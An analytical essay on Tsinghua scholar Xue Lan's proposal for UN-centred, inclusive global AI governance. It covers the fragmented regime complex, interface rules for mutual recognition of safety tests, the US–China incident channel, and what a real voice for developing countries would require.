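# Xue Lan's proposal for UN-centered, inclusive global AI governance

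## Who Xue Lan is and what problem the proposal addresses

Xue Lan is a professor of public policy at Tsinghua University in Beijing and one of China's leading scholars of AI governance, the rules and institutions that steer how people build and use artificial intelligence. He argues that countries should organise global AI governance around the United Nations, let companies and researchers take part alongside governments, and give developing countries a real say. No single document contains the proposal, which Xue has made in speeches, interviews and essays, most fully in *人工智能全球治理的现状与机遇* (October 2026), whose title translates roughly as "The state of global AI governance and its opportunities".

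Xue earned a doctorate in engineering and public policy at Carnegie Mellon University in 1991, taught at George Washington University, and returned to China in 1996. He is now dean of Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG), which the university founded in 2020, and of its Schwarzman College, which runs a master's programme for mostly foreign students. He also chairs China's national expert committee on AI governance and, according to Schwarzman College's *Lan Xue*, serves as a counsellor to the State Council, the Chinese cabinet. At the UN, he belongs to the Committee of Experts on Public Administration, a group of 24 specialists, and he sat on the first Leadership Panel of the Internet Governance Forum, the UN's yearly meeting on internet policy.

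Xue advises the Chinese state but does not speak for it. He holds the UN committee seat in a personal capacity until July 2029, according to Tsinghua University's *Xue Lan has been reappointed as a member of the UN Committee*. China's ambassador in Geneva, Jia Guide, stated the country's position at the UN's first AI dialogue in July 2026, according to Xinhua's *China calls for bridging AI divides at inaugural UN Global Dialogue* (2026).

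It is harder to tell how far Xue's views differ from the government's. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, call Xue an important external adviser to the State Council and note that Chinese university presidents are generally Communist Party officials and that research priorities stay in line with national goals. Consistent with this, the October essay lists what is wrong with global AI governance, then presents a speech by President Xi Jinping as the systematic answer. But Xue can be blunt, as when he told a Chinese conference in April 2024 that many of the country's 130-odd large language models were shells around foreign open-source ones (translated by the newsletter Geopolitechs, 2024). He has also signed two joint statements by Chinese and Western scientists on catastrophic AI risk. It seems fair to read the proposal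 as the view of a well-placed insider, which officials may or may not adopt.

### The summits and the UN process

Governments began a series of AI summits in November 2023 at Bletchley Park in England, where China, the United States, the European Union and others signed a declaration on the risks of the most advanced models. Meetings followed in Seoul in 2024, Paris in 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026. By Xue's count, 89 countries and two international organisations signed the Delhi declaration, but he thinks the series is still only a place to talk.

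Separately, the UN's member states adopted the Global Digital Compact in September 2024. This set of commitments on digital technology included a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on governing it, and a General Assembly resolution created both in August 2025. The panel has 40 members, and its role is modelled on the UN's scientific work on climate. It assesses the evidence so that every government can work from the same facts. Governments then debate how to govern AI at the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

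The Dialogue combines multilateral and multi-stakeholder diplomacy. Only governments take part in a multilateral process, while a multi-stakeholder process also admits companies, researchers and civil society. States alone voted to create the Dialogue, but at the launch in September 2025 Secretary-General António Guterres promised to include technology companies, academics and civil-society groups, according to Fudan University's *United Nations Launches Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2025).

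The first session opened in Geneva on 6 July 2026. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026) reported that Guterres named safety, human rights, capacity and transparency as its priorities and hoped that broad participation would lead to concrete action. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) summarised his speech to the Security Council in November, in which he urged countries to use the Dialogue and the panel to agree on common baselines for frontier systems and common methods of checking risks. That he was still asking for these suggests the session settled none of the hard questions.

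### What a regime complex is

Summits, UN bodies, the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries), regional laws and industry pledges all deal with AI. Scholars of international relations call this arrangement a regime complex: a set of overlapping institutions that govern the same issue with no hierarchy among them. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) adds two conditions: there must be at least three regimes with overlapping membership, and they must interact in ways that can cause problems.

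The opposite arrangement is a single central agency. Trade nearly has one, the World Trade Organization (WTO). In spring 2023, three founders of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, proposed a similar body for very powerful AI, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, and Guterres backed the idea. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) predicted that the world would get a regime complex instead.

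A regime complex also has some order. Its members have their own mandates, staff and rules, and they sometimes coordinate their work without anyone in charge. Cihon and colleagues give the example of several international organisations that have tried to cut greenhouse gases within their own fields, often because the parties to the UN climate convention asked them to. Regional and sectoral trade deals went further and came together to form the WTO, though that took decades.

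Xue gives a more practical explanation in remarks that Geopolitechs translated. He says the UN may not be able to manage many companies, even though it might be assumed to be in charge because it is the biggest body. The Chinese government can regulate Chinese firms but not American ones. Professional associations, foundations and businesses all have a stake in AI and some ability to act, and they want a part in governing it.

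### Five obstacles in 2024, three in 2026

Xue gave that explanation while listing five challenges for AI governance at the China Development Forum in Beijing on 24 March 2024. The China Development Research Foundation recorded the list in *人工智能发展与治理专题研讨会* (2024).

The first was mismatched pace, which English-speaking scholars call the pacing problem, where technology changes faster than the rules meant to govern it. By the time a law has gone through rounds of argument and consultation, the thing it regulates has changed. This is an old complaint about new technology, but Xue later argued that AI makes it worse for two reasons. In *Agile Governance*, a 2026 podcast with the journalist Kaiser Kuo, he said that new frontier models now arrive within months or even weeks of each other, and that AI touches every area of life, whereas biotechnology touches only some. He also told *People's Daily*,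 the Communist Party's newspaper, that societies once had several decades, even a century, to absorb a new technology (translated by the newsletter Pekingnology, 2026).

The second challenge was an information gap between governments and firms. Companies do not know what regulators worry about most, regulators do not know what the technology might do, and at times neither side has the information it needs. The third was that misusing AI is cheap while preventing misuse is expensive. Xue added that prevention costs far more than the harm it might avert. Taken literally, this would be an argument against prevention, but he probably meant that an attacker spends very little compared with a defender, since the first remedy he offered was more research on safety. The fourth challenge was the regime complex. The fifth was geopolitics, by which he meant the technological contest between China and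 the United States and what he described as the suppression of Chinese technology.

A single government regulating AI at home would face the first three of these. Only the last two concern relations between countries, and in this account the UN appears mainly as an example of a body with limited reach. Xue's remedies also mixed domestic and international measures. Besides safety research, he wanted agile governance (quick rules that governments revise often), self-regulation by companies, stronger global governance, and cooperation between the United States and China.

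Over the next year Xue put more emphasis on international governance. In the speech of April 2024 he recalled that in 2020 some technical experts had thought it too early to discuss governing AI. He said ChatGPT changed their minds because human-level AI might arrive much sooner than they had expected. He had just joined well-known scientists in a paper calling for global governance. That July he told a forum in Shanghai that no single regulatory body could manage AI alone, according to *Forum highlights challenges and solutions for global AI governance* (2024), a report in the local newspaper Shine. In February 2025 he introduced a new Chinese network of AI safety institutions at the third summit, in Paris. He said there that global governance is critical because people can still decide in which direction AI goes, how far and how quickly. Ap Dafydd reported the remark in *我们掌握 AI 发展方向,全球治理至关重要*,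 for the Chinese broadcaster CGTN, along with the summit's main news that the United States and Britain had refused to sign the final declaration.

On 30 April 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders asked Xue at a public meeting on Capitol Hill whether the world had come together on AI as it had on nuclear war and pandemics. The Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG) published the exchange in *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026). Xue answered that the world had tried, but not enough and not very effectively. He mentioned the summits, the UN panel and the coming Dialogue, and called these efforts "fragmented". He gave three reasons: the risks are uncertain, so people may not see them coming; technology develops faster than governance; and geopolitics makes it hard for the major AI countries to design anything together.

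Xue's 2026 account of the problem keeps pacing and geopolitics from 2024. It drops the lopsided cost and the information gap, though uncertainty partly overlaps with the information gap. The more interesting change is that Xue listed the regime complex among the causes of weak governance in 2024, but in 2026 he treats fragmentation as part of what he is explaining, with rivalry as one of the explanations.

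A short spoken answer should not be given too much weight. In another *People's Daily* interview, which appears in English in Tracking People's Daily's *Three of China's Leading Scholars Discuss the Future of Global AI Governance*, Xue blamed unilateralism and protectionism for fragmenting the system, but later treated the "complex of mechanisms" as a difficulty in its own right, one that leaves countries in a "maze of rules". In the October essay, he again treats the two as separate problems, arguing that adding more mechanisms has made governance worse because they overlap and nobody coordinates them.

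### Too many institutions, or too much rivalry?

The two diagnoses call for different solutions. Putting the UN at the centre should help if governance is weak because there are too many institutions. But if rivalry between states causes both the weak rules and the large number of institutions, states will bring that rivalry to the UN.

There is decent evidence that fragmentation does harm by itself. Cihon and colleagues describe how, from 1987, the treaty that protects the ozone layer encouraged industry to replace ozone-depleting gases with hydrofluorocarbons. These are potent greenhouse gases, so the policy worked against other agreements meant to stop climate change, and governments did not agree on a fix until the following century. The treaties' different aims were enough to cause this problem without a great-power contest. Fragmentation also has a more obvious cost, because each extra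 forum means more travel, more reporting and more experts to hire. Poorer states and civil-society groups feel this most.

But some of the failures that matter most for AI can't be blamed on having too many institutions. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for years mainly in one forum, the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In 2020 Cihon and colleagues called its progress slow and noted that states with a technological lead broadly opposed a ban. In November 2026 Guterres was still asking governments to start negotiating a binding treaty. The Paris declaration was likewise one text at one summit. By ap Dafydd's account, Washington and London both objected to its content. Washington disliked its references to diversity, gender and disinformation, and London objected that it ignored what governments had agreed at Bletchley about extreme risks.

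Xue himself gives a third case, the European Union, which has one legislature and one binding AI law but still postponed the law's duties for high-risk systems to the end of 2027. He attributes the delay to industrial competition and concludes that most economies retreat from regulation when it threatens their competitiveness. If he is right, competition can weaken rules even where a single institution makes them.

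Rivalry is only part of the explanation, though, even in Xue's preferred version, in which "a few countries" put up barriers against the rest. An early split in AI governance came from the reluctance of the United States within the G7, a group of allies that does not include China. Canada and France proposed an international panel on AI in 2018, the United States blocked it in the G7 the next year, and the talks moved to the OECD. Much of the growth in institutions also came about because AI affects labour, telecommunications, education, shipping and aviation, which already had their own international bodies. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Tallberg, Erman and colleagues, 2023) cites an inventory in which international organisations launched 166 AI initiatives between 2015 and 2021, compared with 154 by national authorities.

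Centralising also has a disadvantage that bears on the first item in Xue's list: large bodies are slow. In 1947, 19 countries negotiated a round of tariff cuts in eight months, while the round that began in 1986, with 125 parties, took 91 months. Cihon and colleagues also doubt that a body will have both wide membership and strict rules. Negotiators of the 2015 Paris climate agreement, for example, weakened its obligations so that the United States could join. Cihon and colleagues warn that a central institution for AI could be the wrong solution, since "the problem may not be structural, but geopolitical".

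On this evidence, the number of institutions is a problem, but not the main one. A stronger UN role could reduce contradictory rules and spare small countries some of the cost of attending so many separate forums, but it could not make the United States or China accept limits they do not want. Xue seems to accept this, because in the October essay he leaves the most sensitive questions to direct talks between major powers.

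## What the UN would do and what other bodies would do

In the October essay, Xue divides global AI governance among several kinds of institution because he thinks no single one can do it all. He calls the UN the main channel. It has the widest membership and the strongest claim to legitimacy, and he wants it to concentrate on core tasks such as capacity building (helping countries to use and govern AI themselves). International standards organisations and national research institutes would handle technical matters, such as testing models for dangerous abilities. Major powers would discuss the most sensitive questions in bilateral talks or small groups.

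Xue gives the UN a modest role. He writes that it is good at hearing every side and building consensus but lacks the resources to put decisions into practice, and he suspects that its strict procedures are too slow for AI. He does not ask it to license models, inspect data centres or set safety limits, and he doubts that it could.

### The missing layer

Behind this division of labour is an argument about what the present system lacks. Spelled out, it runs:

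1. Effective global rules need both legitimacy and the power to carry them out.
2. The UN has legitimacy but lacks resources and speed.
3. Summits set agendas but bind no one.
4. Industry self-regulation is flexible, but companies do not answer to the public for it.
5. So global governance is missing a middle layer with both legitimacy and the power to act.

Xue leaves the first premise unstated. The next two match the findings of his own institute, so those findings are not independent evidence. I-AIIG's *Stride Toward the Measurable AI Governance* (2025) described the output of the UN panel and Dialogue as largely advisory and that of the summits as mostly voluntary promises. Voluntary promises can still achieve something. In *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, a policy memo Xue co-signed, Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) credit the Seoul summit with getting companies to promise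 risk-management plans by the next summit, in Paris.

The UN's AI bodies lack practical power, but a UN body can have it when governments grant it. Under the 1944 Chicago Convention, for example, a country must accept another country's airworthiness certificates if the standards behind them meet the minimum set by the International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency. Aviation is an easier case than AI because every government wants planes to land safely and few see much strategic advantage in laxer rules.

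The argument for a layer with both legitimacy and power also fits poorly with the division of labour, because Xue's design spreads the two across several institutions and relies on them to cooperate. Xue calls the new World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai, an important step towards filling the gap, but he does not say where it belongs in the design.

### Interface rules, and a case that needs them

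Xue warns that dividing the work will make fragmentation worse unless there are "interface rules", his term for rules on how one institution takes up another's results. For example, he asks how the UN process would recognise test standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), and how an agreement between major powers would become a multilateral rule. He does not answer either question or say who would write the interface rules.

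The need is clearest in safety testing. Xue wants mutual recognition of safety evaluations, meaning that one country would accept tests of AI models done in another. Each major country now has its own risk framework, safety thresholds and test procedures, so nobody can properly compare countries' verdicts on a model. Xue also complains that the International Network of AI Safety Institutes is not inclusive, and that India is building a separate network for the Global South, the developing countries taken as a political group. China was not among the International Network's members when Velasco and colleagues listed them.

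A hypothetical case shows where the gaps are. Suppose a Chinese company releases a powerful open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify. Chinese testers examine the model as released, find that it refuses to help with biological weapons, and rate it safe. American testers retrain it to remove the refusals, find that it gives expert help, and rate it dangerous. Both teams have done their work properly. Kenya's health ministry wants to run the model in clinics and has to decide which rating to rely on.

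The two testing institutes first need a rule for accepting each other's results. The Americans would refuse simple mutual recognition because it would oblige them to accept the Chinese result. It would also let developers choose the most lenient tester. So the institutes would have to agree on test conditions, such as whether to remove a model's safeguards and how much expert effort to spend. They would also need a procedure for conflicting results, perhaps a joint retest.

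If they took the dispute to ISO, its experts could write a standard that tells testers to try removing the safeguards of any open-weight model. But the experts could not publish the most revealing test questions, because these would help people who want to build weapons, so ISO would need a way to approve a partly secret test. The standard would also be voluntary. The UN would need a procedure for endorsing it before telling Kenya and everyone else to rely on it, and what that procedure should be is the first of Xue's unanswered questions.

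The American government may want to warn Beijing. There is no rule on what finding should trigger a warning, how much evidence it should include, or whether the other side has to reply. Chinese officials might well see the warning as a pretext for keeping a Chinese competitor out of foreign markets. Xue accuses technologically leading countries of presenting technology blockades as governance.

Suppose the two governments settle the matter privately by agreeing that developers in both countries will keep certain biological data out of future models. Kenya took no part in the talks and may never hear of the result. Someone has to decide what the two powers report to the UN and how other countries can join the deal or object to it, which is Xue's second question. Until someone answers it, a UN trainer could teach Kenyan officials how to evaluate a model and still have two contradictory verdicts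 to give them.

Xue thinks mutual recognition has more international support than any other area and that its political sensitivity is manageable. He is probably right about test methods, since countries might agree fairly soon on how to describe a test, but too hopeful about test conclusions. Accepting a rival's conclusion that a model is safe requires much more trust.

Both of Xue's questions are about bringing something decided outside the UN into a wider process. If governments settle the hardest safety questions elsewhere, the UN would still be central if good interface rules required its recognition before other bodies' results applied to everyone. Without such rules, it would be hard to call the arrangement UN-centered, because the UN would mostly train officials from poorer countries while the US and Chinese governments dealt with safety.

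### The first safety tasks and the US–China channel

Xue wants countries to begin with three dangers: people using AI to design chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; AI attacks on critical infrastructure; and humans losing control of AI systems. He says international agreement is firmest on these dangers and the need for technical cooperation is most urgent. To show the urgency, he cites Mythos, an Anthropic model that can find security flaws on a large scale by itself.

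Xue proposes that WAICO set up its first working groups on these dangers. This is a little puzzling, because he assigns sensitive issues to talks between major powers, and biological weapons and attacks on infrastructure are among the most sensitive AI issues. He also assigns mutual recognition both to WAICO and to the standards bodies and research institutes. Perhaps WAICO would work on shared methods while governments handled the alarming findings, but he does not say so.

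Xue expected China and the United States to first discuss a system for notifying each other about risks from frontier models, the most capable ones. He regards the two countries as the only ones able to build the full range of AI technology themselves. A notification system appeals to him because it is technical and, in his view, non-political, so it could build some basic trust before they try to manage their competition.

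The US and China agreed at a Beijing summit in May 2026 to start a new round of AI safety talks (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese officials in New York and proposed an AI incident alert system that excluded chip export controls (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). Six days later, after Xi's visit to Washington, both governments said they had agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents (CBS News, 2026, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). Xue's essay appeared on 8 October but treats the mechanism as a topic for future talks, so he may have written that passage before the announcement.

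The agreement left unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel and what each side would tell the other, as Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) reported that Bessent was still describing the channel as a plan on 10 November.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). BigGo Finance also reported that the United States had tightened restrictions on advanced chip exports to China just before the meeting. Bessent said the next day that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump,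 Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

An incident channel is also narrower than what Xue describes, because it covers only what has already gone wrong, while a notice about risk could pass on a worrying test result before anyone is harmed. In the invented case, the American finding about the Chinese model might not count as an incident. The wider dialogue could help, because Bessent said it would cover how to assess advanced models before companies deploy them. That would be close to the mutual recognition Xue wants, although he gives that task to technical bodies.

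### Companies, scientists and civil society

Xue's proposal is meant to be multi-stakeholder. In March 2026 he took part in a UN consultation on the coming Dialogue, according to I-AIIG's *Professor Xue Lan Addresses UN Global Dialogue Consultation on AI Governance* (2026). He praised the Dialogue as a chance to bring different perspectives together and asked for interoperability between national and regional approaches, so that different rules can work together without being identical. This resembles the idea of interface rules, but it concerns different countries' rules rather than different institutions' results.

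On the Dialogue's opening day in July, Xue's institute co-hosted an official side event in Geneva for nearly 200 people from governments, international organisations, universities, companies and civil society. I-AIIG (2026) reported that Xue objected to excluding researchers over their nationality. He proposed "safe zones" for scientific cooperation in fields that serve everyone, such as AI safety, and asked national safety institutes to work together more closely. Song Haitao, a member of the UN's scientific panel, argued at the event that closer work with industry would give scientists more access to frontier systems and computing power.

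Twelve days later the institute held a forum in Shanghai for more than 300 people. The speakers included a vice-president of Huawei, officials from several UN agencies and the founder of an Australian charitable foundation, according to I-AIIG's *Tsinghua WAIC 2026 From Consensus to Action* (2026). Xue told the audience that the main difficulty was now how to govern AI in a practical and coordinated way, rather than whether to govern it.

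These meetings let people outside government speak, but that did not give them a formal role. I-AIIG wrote that the Dialogue had brought governments and other participants together "on an equal footing". Natorski (2025) is more sceptical. In *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, he studied the UN and other forums up to mid-2025 and concluded that AI diplomacy looks multi-stakeholder, but that states still decide the agenda, the text and how to carry it out. His study predates the first Dialogue, but governments alone created that forum.

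The October essay does little to change this. It gives scientists a larger role than companies or civil society, because research institutes would help connect the different testing systems. It describes companies mainly as self-regulators with too little accountability, and it gives civil society no task of its own. The small role for companies is a practical weakness as well as a question of fairness. Developers control the models, and outside testers often need their help, especially when a company keeps a model's weights private. If Xue wants countries to rely on each other's tests, someone will have to decide what access companies must give, and he does not say who.

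Other forums have given AI companies more direct access to government leaders. In the summer of 2026, the G7 invited executives of frontier AI companies to the leaders' table at Évian in France, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026).

### A UN agency, or a small group of AI powers

Other designs would give the UN a much larger or much smaller role. Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, proposed a larger one in *Weaving a global network of AI governance*, a July 2023 article in the newspaper *Global Times*. Like Xue, Zeng (2023) described AI governance as a regime complex, and proposed a new UN agency as the hub of the network. The agency would coordinate the existing organisations, which would also cooperate directly with one another, and governments would revise the arrangements from time to time as they learned what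 worked.

Zeng's agency would fill a gap in Xue's plan because, as a hub, it would be the obvious body to write interface rules. In the invented case, it could tell the testing institutes what to report and tell Kenya which results to trust. It would still need information and some compliance from the two strongest AI powers, and Zeng says only that it should coordinate and guide them. Governments would also have to create and fund it, whereas Xue's plan uses bodies that mostly exist already.

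By contrast, the memo by Velasco and colleagues, written before the Paris summit, recommends splitting the summits into two tracks. Track 1 would deal with the governance of the most advanced AI. Members would qualify through factors such as national AI capability, authority over leading developers, concentrations of expert talent, or their own regulation. The memo lists 15 countries and the European Union as likely members, including China, India and the United Arab Emirates but no country from Africa or Latin America. Track 2 would let a broader set of countries discuss how AI could serve the public interest.

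The argument for such a small group is that it can reach concrete agreements more easily than a meeting of every country. The memo's signatories recognized that a small group leaves countries out and asked for ways to include the Global South, but members of Track 1 would still choose the hosts and control the agenda on advanced AI. Leading companies could attend as observers, which is a more definite status than Xue gives them. The summits would coordinate with the UN by aligning meeting dates and sharing information, but this limited link would not make Track 1 agreements binding on non-members.

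Xue was one of the memo's 30 authors but not among those who led the work, and the memo states that authorship does not imply agreement with every recommendation, so it should not be treated as his own plan. The disclaimer seems to be more than a formality, since Zeng also signed the memo although he had earlier called for a UN agency that would leave no one behind. Still, the core group is compatible with Xue's later view that small groups should handle sensitive questions.

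### American opposition

The most obvious objection to any UN-centered plan is that the United States rejects international control of AI. In 2025 it told the General Assembly's committee on disarmament and security that efforts to control AI through the UN or other global bodies were "counterproductive". At the Delhi summit in February 2026, White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios said that AI adoption could not lead to a brighter future under bureaucracy and centralised control. He added, "We totally reject global governance of AI", according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026).

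Trump repeated the position in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, in a speech to leaders of Asia-Pacific economies. CBS News' *Trump and Xi speak at APEC summit ahead of rare joint meeting* (2026) reported that he vowed to block any "globalist regulation" of AI. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which drew on White House pool reports, reported that he opposed "robust regulation". The difference matters somewhat because the second wording could also rule out a strict agreement with China alone. According to both reports, Trump also said that AI has some bad elements and requires care.

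On the same day, he agreed with Xi on the guardrails. American policy therefore seems to allow direct deals with China while rejecting global bodies with authority over AI. Much of Xue's design could still work under this policy. The UN can train officials without American approval, though American money and companies would help. ISO standards are voluntary, and the bilateral talks have already begun.

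These parts would be hard to connect. If the United States and China agreed on a safety rule, Xue would want a way to make it multilateral, and the Trump administration would probably see that as the kind of global governance it has promised to resist. The General Assembly could still endorse the rule by majority vote over US objections, but only as a recommendation.

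## What a voice for developing countries means

Developing countries hold most of the votes in the General Assembly, so a UN-centered system should suit them. But the Assembly can mostly only make recommendations, and many of these countries lack the computers and experts to use AI well, let alone regulate it. Their gains from "inclusive" governance would depend a lot on what "inclusive" means.

A voice for developing countries could mean a seat and a vote where countries make the rules, access to AI, the capacity to use and govern it, or models that work in a country's own languages and fit its culture. A country can have any one of these without the others. Xue wants all four, but he has worked out some in much more detail than others.

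Xue's proposal gives the least detail about the seat developing countries would get. In the October essay, he calls the Global South structurally absent from AI governance. His answer is essentially the UN, which has 193 members and the power to convene them, as he told *People's Daily* in the interview that Pekingnology translated. According to Brookings, the UN has already convened every member state for the first Dialogue. Developing countries would have the most votes at the UN, but Xue gives the harder decisions to standards bodies and to talks between major powers, and he does not ask for more developing-country seats in either.

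Chinese companies already give developing countries a way to access AI by publishing models that anyone can download. Xue would make capacity building a core task of the UN, and he proposes a large training programme under WAICO. On language and culture, he writes that a few languages should not monopolise AI, and he asks China to open high-quality base models that other countries can adapt. He does not say who would pay to collect training text in languages that have little of it online.

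### Why Xue expects the gap to widen

The AI divide is the gap between countries in computing power, data, models, skills and influence over AI rules. Xue's argument starts from the concentration of most of these resources in a few countries and companies. Africa has about 260 data centres, less than 6 percent of the American total, according to *The Differentiated Global South* (Cai and Guan, 2026), a report from Fudan University in Shanghai. Rich countries score 0.68 on the International Monetary Fund's AI readiness index and low-income countries score 0.32, according to China Daily's *Experts praise Beijing's role in bridging global AI divide*.

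He also thinks that gaps in resources, capacity and culture reinforce one another. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) describes how this can happen. Where data centres are scarce and connections poor, researchers struggle to collect and process local data. Foreign companies then train models that underrepresent local languages and values, and people use those models because they have no others. Talented engineers move to countries with better pay and equipment, so the next local model becomes harder to build. Meanwhile, the leading countries and companies gain more influence over technical standards.

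Xue fears that this loop could produce a new "great divergence", the term historians use for the period when industrial Europe pulled away from Asia. He also sees a cultural danger that communities unable to build their own models may end up defined by other people's, which he thinks is worse than having no voice. He uses this danger to explain the demand for "sovereign AI" (systems under national control), calling the demand a defensive reaction to technological colonialism.

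The loop has some exceptions. Okolo and Raji mention emerging AI hubs in cities such as Bangalore, Lagos and São Paulo. Cai and Guan report that programmers outside the United States and Europe now contribute more to open-source projects on GitHub, a code-sharing site, than programmers in Europe do. They add that this has barely changed who controls frontier models and chips.

In Washington in April 2026, Xue argued that the United States and China have a common interest in narrowing the divide. According to the Institute for AI International Governance, he said it would be "frightening" if a few countries had the most powerful tools and the rest had nothing. He did not say what Americans would gain. Perhaps he was relying on the point he had just made that no country is safe unless all are. A government that cannot test models or secure its networks could give attackers a base. But that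 is a stronger reason to help other countries govern AI than to help them compete in it. The two powers also both want to be the supplier of AI to other countries. In KrASIA's *Xi dabbles in AI diplomacy at Shanghai forum with Thai, Cambodian PMs*, the consultant George Chen said that China sees a chance to look like the steadier partner while uncertainty surrounds US export controls on Anthropic's Claude models.

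By July, Xue was making a more hopeful argument. He told *People's Daily* that perhaps only China and the United States can afford to build the largest models, but every country has uses for them, and applying a technology takes innovation too. This seems right as economics, since a country can run a good bus service without making engines. But it assumes basic infrastructure. Vijay Prashad, director of the Tricontinental Institute for Social Research, pointed out at a Beijing forum in October that some Kenyans have no electricity to charge a phone. *学者谈人工智能普惠发展* (China News Service, 2026) also reports his warning that the Global South must not just supply copper and lithium to other countries' AI industries.

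### What China has promised and what it has delivered

China proposed the main UN text on these issues, the General Assembly resolution *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024). The General Assembly adopted it without a vote on 1 July 2024, and more than 140 countries co-sponsored it, according to Xinhua's *UNGA adopts China-proposed resolution on global AI cooperation* (2024). The resolution touches on all four kinds of inclusion. It encourages governments to share technology "on mutually agreed terms", to train people, and to consider many languages when they assemble training data. It also supports the "meaningful participation" of developing countries in AI processes.

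The resolution's wording is weak, however. It "encourages" and "calls upon", sets no targets, and tells UN agencies to work within existing mandates and resources, which probably helps explain why nobody demanded a vote. Guterres has since asked for a voluntary $3 billion Global Fund for AI to pay for skills, data and affordable computing in developing countries, according to a South Centre policy brief by Narayanan and Danish, *Leading Global Artificial Intelligence Governance from Outcomes to Impact* (2026). The fund would equal about one percent of what private investors put into American AI in 2025.

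China made more specific promises on 17 July 2026. In *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, Xi (2026) pledged 5,000 places in AI training and seminars for people from developing countries, AI application centres with six regional groups, and a weather-warning system for 30 countries, all within the next five years.

The weather system, Mazu, combines satellite data with AI forecasting. Xue cites its arrival "in 30 countries" as an example of inclusion that people can feel. But 30 is Xi's target. As of October 2026, the system was running in eight countries, and more than 50 had tried a cloud version, according to Global Times' *China’s Mazu early weather warning box makes global debut* (2026), which cited China's weather agency. Chinese verbs have no tense, so Xue may have meant the plan, but he presents it as an example of something that already exists.

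Mazu is still the most concrete item on his list. Peng (2026), in *China's AI weather warning system Mazu expanding across Global South*, named seven countries that had built it into daily operations by July, including Pakistan and the Solomon Islands. People's Daily (2026), in *China's MAZU initiative expands global access to AI-powered early warnings*, credited the system with supporting Pakistan's flood response and helping Mongolian forecasters predict sandstorms, but gave no figures for accuracy or damage avoided.

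Xue wants WAICO to run large training courses on open-source models, which would build on the popularity of Chinese ones and produce measurable results. Users have downloaded Chinese open-source models more than 10 billion times, according to Xinhua's *Xi calls for equitable global AI governance, unveils new cooperation body* (2026). Downloads are a poor measure of skill, or even of use, because one engineer or automated system can download the same model many times. In August 2025, American models drew about 93 percent of visits to the main chatbot sites and Chinese models about 6 percent, according to RAND figures that the Third World Network reported. Site visits understate use because they exclude people who run downloaded models on their own machines.

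Xi's 5,000 training places are the nearest official commitment. If China spread them evenly over 130 developing countries, each would get fewer than eight a year. That is enough to train a small team in a ministry, but not to staff a regulator, a university department and a few companies. The economist Wan Zhe, of Beijing Normal University, argued in *People's Daily* that training should move from short courses abroad to a steady supply of local talent. Wan's *推进人工智能能力建设国际合作* (2026) adds that local teams should learn by installing and maintaining real systems. In September, Xi proposed a BRICS open-source community with technical training, according to CKGSB Knowledge's *China's AI push to the Global South* (2026). This is close to Xue's idea, but under BRICS rather than the UN.

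Cooperation in farming, health and education is the vaguest of Xue's measures. He writes that China "can" focus on these fields but names no programme. Xi's regional centres might take on the work, although Xi did not say in his speech what they would do. Earlier, at a UN meeting in September 2025, Premier Li Qiang promised 2,000 small projects in developing countries over five years, in health, digital skills and green energy. The pledge does not specify how many of them will use AI. Xue spoke at the same meeting, according to *Professor Lan Xue Attends the United Nations High-Level Meeting*, published by Tsinghua University's Institute for Sustainable Development Goals.

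### Models without a vote, and a vote without models

Suppose a country gets free models and training but has no say over the rules. Its health ministry downloads a Chinese model and adapts it to advise nurses on local diseases. Then the United States and China agree to keep certain biological data out of future models, as in the invented case above. The next version contains less information about dangerous pathogens, including some that the nurses ask about. The ministry can keep using the old version, but it cannot ask for an exception because the country had no part in the negotiations.

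Suppose the General Assembly asks members to endorse an international safety test for AI models. A small island state with a vote but no computing power and nobody who can test a model cannot tell whether the test works in the local language or favours one country's companies. Its delegate will probably vote with the region or with whichever large country sent the best briefing. Cai and Guan find that many small island states already rely heavily on regulatory templates from UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, or from regional organisations.

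The island's vote has some value. The General Assembly approved the members of the UN's scientific panel in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, so a large majority can set up a new body even when some states object. But the country with the models is better off for now, because its nurses can use them. Cai and Guan go further and say that inclusive governance rests on "not seats at the table but capability provision". By capability they mean a country's ability to evaluate models, regulate what it buys, build datasets and get computing power.

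They are probably right that capability should come first, because a government needs much of it to vote sensibly, but developing countries still need a seat. Cameroon's telecommunications minister, Minette Libom Li Likeng, told a forum in Shanghai in July that the Global South must not receive standards set without its voice, according to CGTN's *Global South seeks seat at AI governance table* (2026). Xue's training plan would help the island, but he offers much less to the health ministry, whose problem is that other governments make the decisions.

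### The dependence objection

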